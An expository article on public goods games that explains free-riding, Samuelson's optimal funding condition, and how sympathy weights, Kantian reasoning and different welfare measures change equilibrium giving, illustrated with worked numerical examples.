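# Prosocial donors in public goods games: equilibrium giving and the efficiency of funding mechanisms

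## Public goods, free-riding and the selfish benchmark

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they paid for it. Common examples are street lighting, clean air, national defence and open-source software. Because people can benefit without paying, voluntary gifts tend to raise less money than would be best for the group, and economists have designed taxes, matching schemes and voting rules to make up the shortfall. Much of that work assumes that donors are selfish, so each weighs a gift against only their own benefit. In models of prosocial donors, people also count some of the benefit to others. How much this matters depends on what selfish donors would have done, so the selfish case comes first.

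Economists usually define a public good as one that is non-rival and non-excludable. A good is non-rival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, the property Paul Samuelson started from in 1954. It is non-excludable if nobody can keep non-payers from using it, a criterion Richard Musgrave introduced in 1959. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Bob can pay for a streetlight but cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. Whether a good is excludable depends on technology and law as well as on the good itself. Radio, for example, was a public good until digital technology let broadcasters shut out people who had not paid.

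### Free-riding as an equilibrium

Suppose a radio station would cost 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50, while Sally gets the full 100 for nothing. Bob therefore does better by keeping his money whatever Sally does. He ends with 100 instead of 25 if she pays, and with 0 instead of −50 if she does not. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and the station is not built. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding.

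The outcome in which neither pays is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of contributions from which no donor gains by changing only their own. Prajapati (2025), in *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory*, writes this as an inequality. With everyone else's contribution held fixed, each donor i's payoff from the equilibrium gift must be at least as high as i's payoff from any other gift. The definition considers only one donor changing at a time. Bob and Sally would both prefer the outcome where both pay, but neither gains by paying alone.

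### The best funding level

Most public goods, unlike the radio station, can operate at many levels of funding. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) set out a simple model for such goods in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, the paper that proposed the matching rule called quadratic funding. The funding level F is the total money the good receives. Each donor i has a personal benefit u_i(F), the value of the good to i, in money, when its funding is F. This benefit rises with F at a decreasing rate, so its curve is concave. In a park, for example, money spent on the first paths adds more benefit than the same amount spent later on a fourth bench. The slope of the curve, u_i′(F), is i's marginal benefit, the value to i of one more small unit of funding when the good already has F.

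Social welfare is the sum of everyone's personal benefits minus the full cost of the good. For N people:

W(F) = u_1(F) + u_2(F) + … + u_N(F) − F

W does not depend on who pays, because the group pays F in total however its members divide it. Buterin and colleagues deliberately leave fairness aside and assume that society has already settled the distribution of wealth by other means.

Now raise funding by one small unit. Everyone enjoys the same unit, so the group gains the sum of all N marginal benefits, and it pays 1. While the sum is above 1, the group does better by spending more. Once the sum has dropped below 1, the group has spent too much. Each marginal benefit falls as F grows, so the sum crosses 1 only once, and the best funding level is the one at which

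u_1′(F) + u_2′(F) + … + u_N′(F) = 1

If the sum of marginal benefits is 1 or less even at F = 0, the group should leave the good unfunded. Economists call this equation Samuelson's condition, although Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, notes that Howard Bowen had it in 1943 and Erik Lindahl even earlier. The benefits are added together because one unit of a public good serves everybody, whereas a loaf of bread feeds only the person who eats it, so each buyer compares its price with their own marginal benefit.

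Measuring benefits in money simplifies the model by assuming that a person's willingness to pay for more of the good does not depend on their wealth. The model then has one best funding level regardless of who holds the wealth, which other kinds of preferences guarantee only in special cases. The assumption fails for Claude and Dorothy, a two-person household in Bergstrom's lecture notes. Claude cares more about the shared good relative to private spending, and the best amount of it ranges from half to two-thirds of the household's wealth, depending on how the two divide the rest. Bergstrom adds that if willingness to pay were independent of wealth, rich communities would choose the same public goods as poor ones, and the evidence strongly contradicts this. The assumption is safest where gifts are small compared with the donors' wealth.

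### What selfish donors give

Under direct giving, the good receives exactly the sum of the contributions, with no matching money on top. A selfish donor takes the others' gifts as given and picks the contribution c_i that makes u_i(F) − c_i as large as possible. One more unit from i raises F by one unit, so i gains u_i′(F) and pays 1. Donor i therefore goes on giving while u_i′(F) is above 1, and stops where

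u_i′(F) = 1

This condition matches Samuelson's except that the left side has only one marginal benefit instead of the sum of all N. Donors therefore stop giving before funding reaches the level that maximises social welfare, a result called under-provision.

An example with 25 identical donors illustrates the size of the shortfall. Each donor's personal benefit is 2 ln(F + 1), where ln is the natural logarithm. This benefit is zero when the good has no money and rises more slowly as funding grows, with slope 2/(F + 1).

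For the group, 25 of these slopes must add up to 1:

- 25 × 2/(F + 1) = 50/(F + 1) = 1, so F = 49
- W(49) = 50 ln 50 − 49 ≈ 195.6 − 49 = 146.6

For a selfish donor, one slope must equal 1:

- 2/(F + 1) = 1, so F = 1
- W(1) = 50 ln 2 − 1 ≈ 34.7 − 1 = 33.7

The public good receives about 2 per cent of the money it should have, and the group gets about 23 per cent of the welfare it could have. The welfare share is higher because the first unit of money adds far more welfare than the forty-ninth.

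If the 25 donors agreed to pay 49/25 = 1.96 each, any one of them would gain by backing out while the others paid. That donor would save 1.96. Funding would drop from 49 to 47.04, reducing the donor's own benefit by 2 ln(50/48.04), or about 0.08, for a net gain of 1.88. The other 24 would also lose about 0.08 each. The group's total loss of 2.00 is slightly more than the 1.96 saved, but the defector bears only a twenty-fifth of it. The same problem arises at F = 1, where a second unit of funding would be worth 20.3 to the 25 donors together but only 0.81 to the donor who paid for it, less than its cost of 1.

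The equilibrium determines the total given but not how donors split it. Every donor might give 0.04, or one might give the whole unit and the rest nothing, and no one would want to change their gift in either case. The split is undetermined because the model measures benefit in money. The more general model of voluntary giving in *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) has exactly one equilibrium under weak assumptions.

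#### Larger groups

With N donors of this kind, the best funding level is 2N − 1, while the selfish level is 1 for any N. Each additional donor adds their marginal benefit to the group's total but doesn't change what any other donor privately gains from giving.

| Donors | Best funding level | Selfish funding level | Best welfare | Welfare under selfish giving | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
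| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 70% |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 14.0 | 5.9 | 42% |
| 25 | 49 | 1 | 146.6 | 33.7 | 23% |
| 100 | 199 | 1 | 860.7 | 137.6 | 16% |

How quickly the gap grows depends on the shape of the benefit curve. An exercise in the textbook chapter *Chapter 8 Public Goods* considers two people who together spend S on a playground that is worth √S to each of them. They would voluntarily build one of size ¼, while the best size is 1, so even with only two people the playground is a quarter of the size it should be. The same chapter describes a neighbourhood park that becomes less pleasant as more households use it. As the neighbourhood grows, the best size for the park increases, but the size households voluntarily fund shrinks because crowding lowers what each household gets for its own money.

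The pattern also holds when benefits are not valued in money. In Prajapati's example, roommates each have ten hours a week to divide between cleaning a shared home and reading, and an hour of cleaning is worth more to someone who still has plenty of time to read. With two roommates, each cleans for 2 hours in equilibrium, though both would be better off if each cleaned for 3 hours 20 minutes. With N roommates, each cleans for 10/(2N + 1) hours in equilibrium. For 25 roommates, that is about 12 minutes a week, while the best amount per person is still 3 hours 20 minutes.

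#### Unequal valuations

When donors differ, each has a stopping point, the funding level at which their own marginal benefit falls to 1. A donor raises funding to that point if others have not already done so, and otherwise gives nothing. The donor with the highest stopping point therefore pays for everything.

Suppose one of the 25 donors instead has a benefit of 3 ln(F + 1), and the other 24 are unchanged. This keen donor gives until 3/(F + 1) = 1, which is at F = 2. The others' marginal benefit is then only 2/3, so they give nothing. The keen donor pays 2 for a benefit of 3.30 and nets 1.30, which is less than the 2.20 each of the others gets, even though the keen donor values the good more.

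A second problem is that donors' wishes are hard to infer from their gifts. If the other 24 had valued the good half as much, funding would still have been 2, but the best level would have fallen from 50 to 26. The course notes *Examples of public goods decision processes, given logarithmic valuation* (2011) give the general result that, with logarithmic benefits, the best amount is proportional to the sum of everyone's valuations, while uncoordinated giving produces an amount proportional to the single largest valuation.

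### The linear game used in laboratories

Experimenters mostly work with a simpler version, the linear public goods game. Each of n players receives an endowment E and secretly decides how much of it, c_i, to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a number m and divides the result equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Player i goes home with

E − c_i + (m/n) × (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n)

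The ratio m/n is the marginal return per person, the amount each player receives from one unit in the pot, whoever contributed it. Experimenters set m between 1 and n, so each unit contributed returns more than one unit to the group (m) but less than one to the giver (m/n). In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, ten students have €10 each and the experimenter doubles the pot, so the marginal return is 0.20. If all ten give everything, each leaves with €20. If one student gives nothing and the rest give everything, that student leaves with €28 and the others with €18. Among selfish players, the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to give, which leaves everyone with €10.

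In this game, each player's benefit rises linearly with the pot instead of flattening out. The marginal benefits sum to m, which is greater than 1, at every level of the pot, so the group always does best when everyone gives everything. Selfishness is easy to test because the selfish prediction is exactly zero and any gift departs from it. However, over-provision, a funding level above the best one, is impossible because the best level is already the most that players can give. Studying it requires a curved benefit like the one in the 25-donor example.

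Real players contribute more than the selfish benchmark predicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, total contributions are typically between 40 and 60 per cent of the social optimum. They decline when the same people play repeatedly, though never to zero. Some of the early giving may be due to inexperience, since players need time to notice that they earn more by keeping their money. But inexperience is a poor explanation for contributions that continue after many rounds, or for charitable donations by people who have had years to notice that giving leaves them with less money.

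*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) models donors who add every other person's benefit, multiplied by a sympathy weight, to their own. Each donor then compares the cost of a gift with their own marginal benefit plus part of the other 24 people's, so direct giving rises above F = 1 towards 49. A matching scheme designed for selfish donors can then push funding above 49.

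## How concern for others enters a donor's utility

Models of prosocial donors differ in how they set the sympathy weights and in what those weights multiply.

### From one weight to a table of weights

The simplest model gives everyone else the same weight. Miller and colleagues trace it to 1881, when the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics*, posited a coefficient of sympathy. Call the coefficient α. Donor i's prosocial utility is then

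û_i(F) = u_i(F) + α × (the sum of u_j(F) over everyone else)

A donor with α = 0 is selfish, while one with α = 1 values everyone's benefit as much as their own, as a utilitarian would. The donor still pays for their own gift in full, so they choose the contribution c_i that maximizes û_i(F) − c_i.

In the example with 25 donors, selfish donors stop giving at F = 1, where the next unit is worth 1 to each person. A donor with α = 0.1 also counts a tenth of that value for each of the other 24 people, so the next unit is worth 1 + 2.4 = 3.4 to this donor, who keeps giving.

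A single coefficient treats a close friend and a stranger alike. Miller and colleagues therefore use a full table of sympathy weights, in which α_ij is how much donor i counts one unit of donor j's benefit:

û_i(F) = α_i1 u_1(F) + α_i2 u_2(F) + … + α_iN u_N(F)

The weight on oneself, α_ii, is 1. Setting every other entry to the same number gives Edgeworth's model again, and setting them all to 0 gives selfish donors. A table for three people might look like this:

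| Donor | Weight on Ann | Weight on Ben | Weight on Cara | Weight on others in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cara | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a park is worth 10 to Ann, 20 to Ben and 40 to Cara. Ann gives Ben's benefit a weight of 0.3 and Cara's a weight of 0.1, so her prosocial utility from the park is 10 + 6 + 4 = 20. Ben gives Ann's benefit a weight of 0.5 and Cara's no weight, so his is 5 + 20 = 25. Cara counts only her own benefit, so hers is 40. Sympathy can therefore be unequal, as between Ann and Ben, or one-sided, as between Ann and Cara.

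The biologist William Hamilton derived one way to set the weights in such a row in 1964. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours animals that weight a relative's reproductive success by how closely the two are related. The weight is 1/2 for a full sibling, 1/4 for a half-sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin.

Models of giving mostly use coarser patterns of weights. *Localized Prosocial Preferences, Public Goods and Common-Pool Resources* (Tilman, Dixit and Levin, 2018) uses one weight for members of a person's group and a smaller one for outsiders. *Altruism, Collectivism and Egalitarianism* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2023) places people in a network where each decides whether to invest in a good that benefits only themselves and their neighbours. Altruists give each neighbour they care about the same weight, between 0 and 1, and collectivists give every neighbour a weight of 1. A collectivist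 therefore counts all of the investment's benefits as well as its cost, so investing changes their utility by the same amount as it changes social welfare.

#### The prosocial budget and how donors divide it

A table for 25 donors has 600 weights that donors place on one another. Miller and colleagues generate all of them from two numbers, B and z. The prosocial budget B is the sum of one donor's weights on everyone else, shown in the last column of the table above. z is the share of that budget that goes to the other members of the donor's own group.

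They divide 25 donors into five groups of five, so each donor has 4 fellow members and 20 outsiders. The weights are

- zB/4 on each fellow member
- (1 − z)B/20 on each outsider

With B = 0.5 and z = 1/6, every other person gets the same weight, about 0.021. At z = 1/2, each fellow member gets 0.0625 and each outsider 0.0125. At z = 1, each fellow member gets 0.125 and outsiders get nothing. The largest budget that Miller and colleagues simulate is 2, meaning a donor cares twice as much about everyone else combined as about themselves. Spread evenly, it still gives each other person a weight of only 1/12.

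If all 25 donors benefit equally from the good, each donor's prosocial utility is (1 + B) times their personal benefit, whoever receives the sympathy, so the share z has no effect on how much they value the good. The share matters when some groups value the good more than others.

If Edgeworth's coefficient α stays fixed as a group grows, the budget B grows too, since B = (N − 1)α with equal weights. A coefficient of 0.1 gives a budget of 0.1 in a pair, 2.4 among 25 people and 9.9 among 100. If the budget stays fixed instead, each person's share of it shrinks as more people join. A modeller who extends a result from a small group to a large one has to decide which of the two to hold constant.

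Miller and colleagues regard the weights as an abstraction that stands for many kinds of social tie, and do not think anyone could measure them directly. The same weight can also mean different things in different models, depending on what it multiplies.

### Other people's benefit or their whole utility

In the formulas so far, Ann cares about the benefit Ben gets from the park. She might instead care about Ben's overall happiness, which depends partly on his sympathy for Ann and Cara. Jamison (2011) argues for this second approach in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, reasoning that if people help because they are glad when others are happy, then they care about the other person's final utility. Jamison allows that firms may be an exception, since a firm probably cares about a rival's profits and not about how the rival feels.

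Utility-based concern is circular, since Ann's utility depends on Ben's and Ben's depends on Ann's. Write U_i for person i's whole utility and a_ij for the weight i puts on j's whole utility, with a_ii = 0. Then

U_i = u_i + a_i1 U_1 + a_i2 U_2 + … + a_iN U_N

Collect the weights in a matrix A and the utilities and benefits in columns U and u, and the whole system becomes U = u + AU. Moving AU to the left gives (I − A)U = u, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

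U = (I − A)⁻¹ u = u + Au + A²u + A³u + …

The first term in the series is each person's own benefit. The second adds their sympathy for others' benefits, the third adds their sympathy for others' sympathy, and so on. *The pursuit of happiness* (Princepe, Mazzarisi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same series to add up all the paths along which one person's fortunes affect another's happiness.

#### When the circle has a solution

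The series has a finite total only if the rounds shrink, which they do if each person's weights on others' utilities add up to less than 1. Each diagonal entry of I − A, which is 1, is then larger than the combined size of the other entries in its row, so the matrix has what is called a dominant diagonal. Bergstrom's *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (1999) showed that the theory of these matrices covers the well-behaved cases, in which the circular system gives each person a single utility for any allocation of goods.

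The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. With two people, the product of their weights need only be below 1, so the first could put a weight of 1.5 on the second's utility if the second put a weight of 0.5 on the first's.

*Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) gives examples of what goes wrong otherwise. If each of two people has a utility of 1 plus the other's utility, no pair of numbers fits both equations. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, the equations hold when both utilities are 0 and when both are 1. In a third example, each person's utility is their own benefit plus twice the other's utility. The equations have one solution, but in it both utilities fall when either person's benefit rises. Jamison avoids such solutions by defining utility as the limit of the rounds, which does not exist here because utility grows without bound from round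 to round.

Benefit-based weights avoid this problem because each donor's utility depends on other people's benefits, not on their utilities. A budget of 2 over other people's benefits is well defined, whereas 25 identical donors with a budget of 2 over one another's utilities would have no sensible utility.

#### Translating one kind of budget into the other

If the circular system has a solution, that solution is an ordinary weighted sum of benefits. The weights in the sum differ from the weights in A, which makes numbers difficult to compare.

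Take the 25 identical donors and let each spread a budget of 0.5 evenly over the other 24 people's utilities. Each weight is 0.5/24, or about 0.021. If everyone's benefit rises by 1, each person's utility rises by 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Solving the matrix equation shows where the 2 comes from:

- 50/49, or about 1.02, comes from the donor's own benefit
- 2/49, or about 0.04, comes from each other person's benefit, which makes 0.98 for all 24

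The weight on the donor's own benefit exceeds 1 because the other donors are pleased when this donor gains, which pleases the donor in turn. The cost of a gift is also multiplied by 1.02, for the same reason. Dividing everything by 1.02 returns the weights on the donor's own benefit and on the cost to 1, and leaves a weight of exactly 0.04 on each other person's benefit. The weights on the 24 others sum to 0.96, so a budget of 0.5 over others' utility leads to the same choices as a budget of 0.96 over their benefit.

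For a utility-based budget b, spread evenly among 25 donors, the equivalent benefit-based budget is b/(1 − b + b/24).

| Budget over others' utility | Equivalent budget over others' benefit | Equivalent weight on each other person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 2.67 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 6.55 | 0.27 |

The gap is negligible for weak sympathy and very large for strong sympathy. As b approaches 1, the equivalent weight on every other person also approaches 1, so donors behave almost like utilitarians even though they put a weight of less than 1/24 on any other person's utility.

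This extra sympathy does not arise with only two people. Solving their two equations gives U_1 = (u_1 + a_12 u_2)/(1 − a_12 a_21), so person 1 weighs person 2's benefit at a_12 relative to their own, just as in a benefit-based model. In larger groups, the extra sympathy comes through third parties. If Ann cares about Ben, who cares about Cara, Ann gives Cara's benefit more weight than her direct concern for Cara would suggest. An experiment with pairs therefore cannot use this effect to distinguish the two kinds of concern, even though they predict quite different behaviour in a group of 25.

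Ray and Vohra also prove a theorem about utility-based concern. If other people affect a person only through their utilities, and the circular system is well behaved, then every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. The result holds for spite as well as sympathy. It does not rule out free-riding, however, because a neighbour's gift to a public good benefits Ann directly, whether or not giving it makes the neighbour happier.

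### Whether other people's costs count

A donor who values Ben's enjoyment of the park may or may not care what Ben paid for it. Miller and colleagues include other people's benefits in the donor's utility but subtract only the donor's own gift, as do Li and colleagues. Tilman and colleagues instead give weight to others' incomes, which depend on both the public good and the money others have left for private spending after contributing.

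Under direct giving, whether a donor's concern for others includes the cost of their gifts makes no difference in the 25-donor example. A donor at a Nash equilibrium takes everyone else's gifts as fixed, so the donor's own gift cannot change those costs. In the model of Tilman and colleagues, others' costs matter even under direct giving, because the value of more public good to a neighbour can depend on how much private spending the neighbour has left.

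Costs matter much more when taxes pay for the good. Suppose an equal tax on the 25 donors covers all of F, so each pays F/25. Each donor has a budget of B = 0.5 and is asked which funding level they prefer.

- If they count other people's taxes as well as benefits, they want 1.5 × (2 ln(F + 1) − F/25) to be as large as possible. The answer is F = 49, the level that maximises social welfare.
- If they count other people's benefits but only their own tax, they want 1.5 × 2 ln(F + 1) − F/25 to be as large as possible. The answer is F = 74, at which social welfare falls from 146.6 to 141.9.

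Donors who care about the benefits others receive but not the costs others bear will thus favor spending other people's money. Miller and colleagues avoid this issue by assuming that outside funders supply the matching money, so no donor in their model pays a tax. Their results may not hold for a fund that donors finance themselves.

### Whether the weight on oneself shrinks

With α_ii fixed at 1, a donor who becomes more sympathetic adds concern for others and loses none for themselves. Other modellers treat concern as a fixed total to divide. Princepe and colleagues write a person's happiness as

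U_i = (1 − q_i)π_i + p_i1 U_1 + p_i2 U_2 + … + p_iN U_N

where π_i is i's own payoff, p_ij is the weight on j's happiness, and q_i is the sum of those weights. A person who cares more about others cares less about their own payoff, which Princepe and colleagues intend as a way to capture the material cost of caring. They keep q_i below 1, so the circular system always has a solution.

For a single donor with benefit-based concern, the difference is mostly one of units. Someone who puts a weight of 1 − q on their own payoff, including the cost of the gift, and spreads a weight of q over other people's benefits acts like a donor with B = q/(1 − q). For example, B is 1 when q is 1/2, and 2 when q is 2/3.

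The translation works only if the shrinking weight also applies to the cost of the gift. If the donor's own benefit shrinks but the cost still counts in full, the weights on benefits add up to 1. In the 25-donor example, the next unit would then be worth the same to a sympathetic donor as to a selfish one, so sympathy would not raise giving.

With utility-based concern, a shrinking self-weight also changes whom people favour. Jamison shows this in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs a player 3 and gives the other player 9, so a player cooperates if they give the other's payoff more than 1/3 of the weight they give their own. Jamison's altruist puts 1/2 on their own payoff and 1/2 on the other player's utility. Against a selfish opponent, this altruist weighs the two payoffs equally and cooperates. Against a fellow altruist, they give the other's payoff 1/2 the weight of their own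 and still cooperate. Against an opponent who enjoys doing better than others, they give it only 1/3 the weight and are indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

It therefore takes less altruism to cooperate with a selfish person than with an altruistic one. Jamison attributes this to defection hurting a selfish opponent more, since an altruistic one takes some comfort in the defector's gain. But this result depends on the shrinking self-weight. If both players give their own payoff a weight of 1, the altruist's relative weight on the opponent is the same however altruistic the opponent is. The effect also disappears in a group of identical donors, because everyone's self-weight shrinks equally, and q = 1/2 again corresponds to B = 0.96.

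### Fairness and Kantian rules

A weighted sum does not easily explain why people split money with others. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum, usually about $10, with a stranger. A player who values the stranger's dollars less than their own keeps everything, and one who values them more gives everything away. Jamison needs a curved utility function to explain a split, and with one such function the player keeps $8.54 of $10. The problem is smaller for public goods with falling marginal benefits, because even a linear weighting leads donors to stop before giving everything. Still, several economists have replaced the weighted sum altogether. Below, π_i is i's personal benefit minus i's gift.

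Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), model people who dislike inequality. Their utility is

π_i − d × (average amount by which others are ahead of i) − g × (average amount by which i is ahead of others)

Both averages include all the other people, and being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so d ≥ g. Suppose the 25 donors all give the same amount. A donor who gives one unit less saves 1 and loses u′(F), but also loses g by moving ahead of everyone else. A donor who gives one unit more falls behind and loses d. Nobody changes their gift as long as u′(F) lies between 1 − g and 1 + d. With d and g both at 0.5, any funding level from 1/3 to 3 can be an equilibrium.

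Sympathy weights instead produce a single total. When others give more, a sympathetic donor finds the next unit less valuable and gives less, whereas an inequality-averse donor may give more to keep level with the rest. An inequality-averse donor may also punish someone who is ahead by paying to make them poorer, which a donor with only positive sympathy weights never does.

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin stay closer to sympathy in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002). In their social-welfare preferences, utility is

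(1 − λ)π_i + λ × [δ × (the lowest payoff in the group) + (1 − δ) × (the sum of all payoffs)]

If δ is 0, this reduces to Edgeworth's model with α = λ and other people's costs included. If δ is positive, the worst-off person gets extra weight. For λ = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, a donor who is not the worst off puts a weight of 0.8 on their own payoff, 0.4 on the worst-off person's and 0.2 on anyone else's. Such a donor favours a shelter over a concert hall of equal total benefit if the shelter serves the poorest person, while a donor with equal sympathy weights is indifferent. Li and colleagues go further and model egalitarian donors who care only about the neighbour with the smallest benefit.

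Kantian models involve no concern for others' welfare. A Kantian asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, in *Homo Moralis* (2013), mix this question with self-interest. If a person takes action x and the other person takes action y, the first person's utility is

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

where κ runs from 0 for a selfish person to 1 for a full Kantian. The matching formula for 25 identical donors gives the next unit a value of (1 − κ)u′(F) + 25κu′(F), since funding would rise by 25 units if everyone gave one more. This equals (1 + 24κ)u′(F), exactly the value for a sympathetic donor with α = κ. When identical donors give equal amounts, a researcher who sees only the total cannot tell the two motives apart.

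Sympathetic and Kantian donors differ when a gift is useless unless others give too. Suppose two donors must each pay 1 to fund a good worth 2 to each of them, and any money paid is lost if either holds back. A sympathetic donor who expects the other not to pay keeps the money, however strong their sympathy, because the gift would help nobody. A Kantian with the same expectation puts a weight of 1 − κ on the loss of 1 from paying alone and a weight of κ on the net gain of 1 if both paid, and so pays if κ is above 1/2.

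John Roemer's *Kantian Equilibrium* (2010) leaves donors selfish and changes the definition of equilibrium. Gifts are in equilibrium when no donor would want everyone's gifts to rise or fall by the same percentage, rather than when no donor wants to change only their own gift. In the 25-donor example with equal gifts, a 1 per cent rise costs each donor 1 per cent of F/25 and brings them 1 per cent of F × u′(F). The two are equal when u′(F) = 1/25, at F = 49. Selfish donors who reason this way would fund the good at its best level with a prosocial budget of zero.

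## Which welfare measure to judge by when donors care about each other

A funding level of 49 is best for the 25 donors if welfare means the sum of their personal benefits minus the cost. But donors who care about one another also gain when others benefit, so an economist could add up their prosocial utilities instead. This can change the best level, depending on how the cost enters the sum.

### Three ways to add up welfare

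Suppose each of N donors puts the same sympathy weight α on each of the others, so that B = (N − 1)α. Donor i pays t_i towards the good, and the payments add up to F.

The *personal measure* leaves sympathy out:

(sum of personal benefits) − F

The *one-sided measure* adds up the donors' prosocial utilities from the good and subtracts the cost once. Each person's benefit enters their own utility with weight 1 and the other N − 1 utilities with weight α, so its total weight is 1 + B:

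(1 + B) × (sum of personal benefits) − F

The *two-sided measure* assumes that donors sympathise with what others pay as well as with what they receive. The total weight of 1 + B then applies to each person's net benefit, u_j(F) − t_j:

(1 + B) × (sum of personal benefits − F)

This is the personal measure multiplied by a constant, so both are highest at the same funding level. Under the one-sided measure, the next unit is worth funding until the sum of marginal benefits falls to 1/(1 + B) instead of 1. For the 25 donors, this happens when 50/(F + 1) = 1/(1 + B), or F = 49 + 50B. With B = 1, the best funding level is 99.

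| Measure, with B = 1 | Welfare at F = 49 | Welfare at F = 99 | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 146.6 | 131.3 | 49 |
| One-sided | 342.2 | 361.5 | 99 |
| Two-sided | 293.2 | 262.5 | 49 |

Raising funding from 49 to 99 costs the group 50 and adds 34.7 in personal benefits. The one-sided measure counts the 34.7 twice and the 50 once, which turns a loss of 15.3 into a gain of 19.3. If the donors share the cost equally, each pays 2 more for an extra benefit of 1.39 and so loses 0.61. A donor who also cares about the others' losses loses 1.23 in prosocial utility. The change therefore counts as an improvement under the one-sided measure, even though all 25 such donors would oppose it.

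### Sympathy for benefits but not for costs

Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, illustrates the mistake with Alice and Bob, who live together and could rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. The apartment has a study only Alice would use and a lounge only Bob would use. Each would pay $100 for their own room and $50 for the other to have theirs. The total benefit is $300 if the sympathetic $50s are counted, which is more than the extra rent, but only $200 if they are left out, which is less.

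If they move and split the rent, each pays $125 for a lounge worth $100 and loses $25. Each also counts half of the other's $25 loss, for a total loss of $37.50. Because Alice cares about Bob, she gains $50 from his use of the lounge but loses $62.50 from his share of the rent, and the $300 total leaves out that $62.50. The move is worthwhile only if the extra rent is below $200, the sum of the two private values.

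Miller and colleagues judge welfare by personal benefits for a similar reason. Donors may use prosocial utility to decide what to give, they argue, but adding those utilities together would count the same benefits more than once. With equal sympathy, this double counting is harmless if it applies to benefits and costs alike. It distorts the answer when benefits get the larger multiplier, and the distortion grows with sympathy:

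| Prosocial budget B | Best level, one-sided measure | Personal measure at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 146.6 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 141.9 |
| 2 | 149 | 101.5 |
| 4 | 249 | 27.1 |
| 24 | 1,249 | −892.5 |

In the last row, every donor values everyone else's benefit as much as their own, and following the one-sided measure leaves them far worse off than they would be without the good.

Some surveys find large budgets. Bergstrom cites one by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina, whose respondents said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone. If the larger sum includes what they would pay for their own safety, B is about 4. At that budget, the 25 donors would have less welfare if they followed the one-sided measure than the 33.7 they would get by giving selfishly. But the survey questions were hypothetical,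 and the answers may overstate people's sympathy.

The answers to such questions also depend on their wording. If a surveyor asks Alice and Bob what they would pay for the larger apartment, each says $150. If the surveyor asks for the most they would pay when the other has to pay the same, or what their own room is worth to them, each says $100. Bergstrom finds the same ambiguity in surveys that ask what a household would pay for a 10 per cent increase in the whooping crane population. Some people may imagine making a gift that achieves the increase by itself, while others imagine a tax on everyone like them. Bergstrom argues that comparisons of benefits and costs should use the answer about the tax.

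### Concern for what people get

This argument assumes that Alice cares about Bob's well-being as Bob sees it, which economists call pure altruism. In the published version of the paper, Bergstrom (2006) states explicitly that private valuations are the right ones if concern for others respects their private preferences.

Alice might instead want Bob to have a lounge to relax in, without caring what he pays for it. If Bob feels the same way about her study, each pays $125 and gains $150: $100 from their own room and $50 from the other's. Both come out $25 ahead at a rent that pure altruists should refuse. People have this kind of concern if they would pay for a neighbour's vaccination but would not give the neighbour the same sum in cash.

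The one-sided measure is the accurate one for donors like this. In the earlier equal-tax example, they wanted F = 74 with B = 0.5, and all 25 of them want F = 99 with B = 1. Donors may also fall between the two cases. If they weight others' payments half as much as others' benefits, the best level is 65.7. Bergstrom reports that Michael Jones-Lee also reached an intermediate value for people who care mainly about others' safety.

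The case for counting sympathy is therefore strongest when donors care about particular goods, but such concern can be paternalistic. At F = 99, each donor's own benefit from the last 50 units is smaller than their share of the cost. Those units are justified only because other people want that donor to have more of the good.

### When some people are better liked

When sympathy is unequal, the two-sided measure no longer agrees with the personal one. The two-sided measure weights each person's net benefit by the sum of everyone's sympathy weights for that person, including the 1 they put on themselves. In the earlier table for Ann, Ben and Cara, these sums are the column totals, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1.

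The park was worth 10 to Ann, 20 to Ben and 40 to Cara. Suppose it costs 72. By the personal measure it loses 2, and by the one-sided measure it gains 13. The two-sided result depends on who pays:

- If they split the cost equally, welfare falls by 8.6.
- If Ann pays, it falls by 23.
- If Cara pays, it rises by 5.8.

By the two-sided measure, building a park that costs more than it is worth is an improvement as long as the person the others care about least pays for it. Cara ends up 32 worse off. Moving money from Cara to Ann without building a park would also raise the total, by 0.4 for each unit moved.

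The one-sided measure gives the same result as if an outsider whom none of the three cares about paid the cost. A fund that matches donations with outside money is roughly in that outsider's position.

The problem disappears if each person's share of the next unit's cost equals their own marginal benefit from it. Nobody then gains or loses from that unit, so others have no gain or loss to sympathise with. The two-sided measure therefore has the same best level as the personal one, however unequal the sympathy. Bergstrom describes a proposal by Per-Olov Johansson to build this into surveys by asking people what they would pay if each other person paid a tax equal to that person's private valuation.

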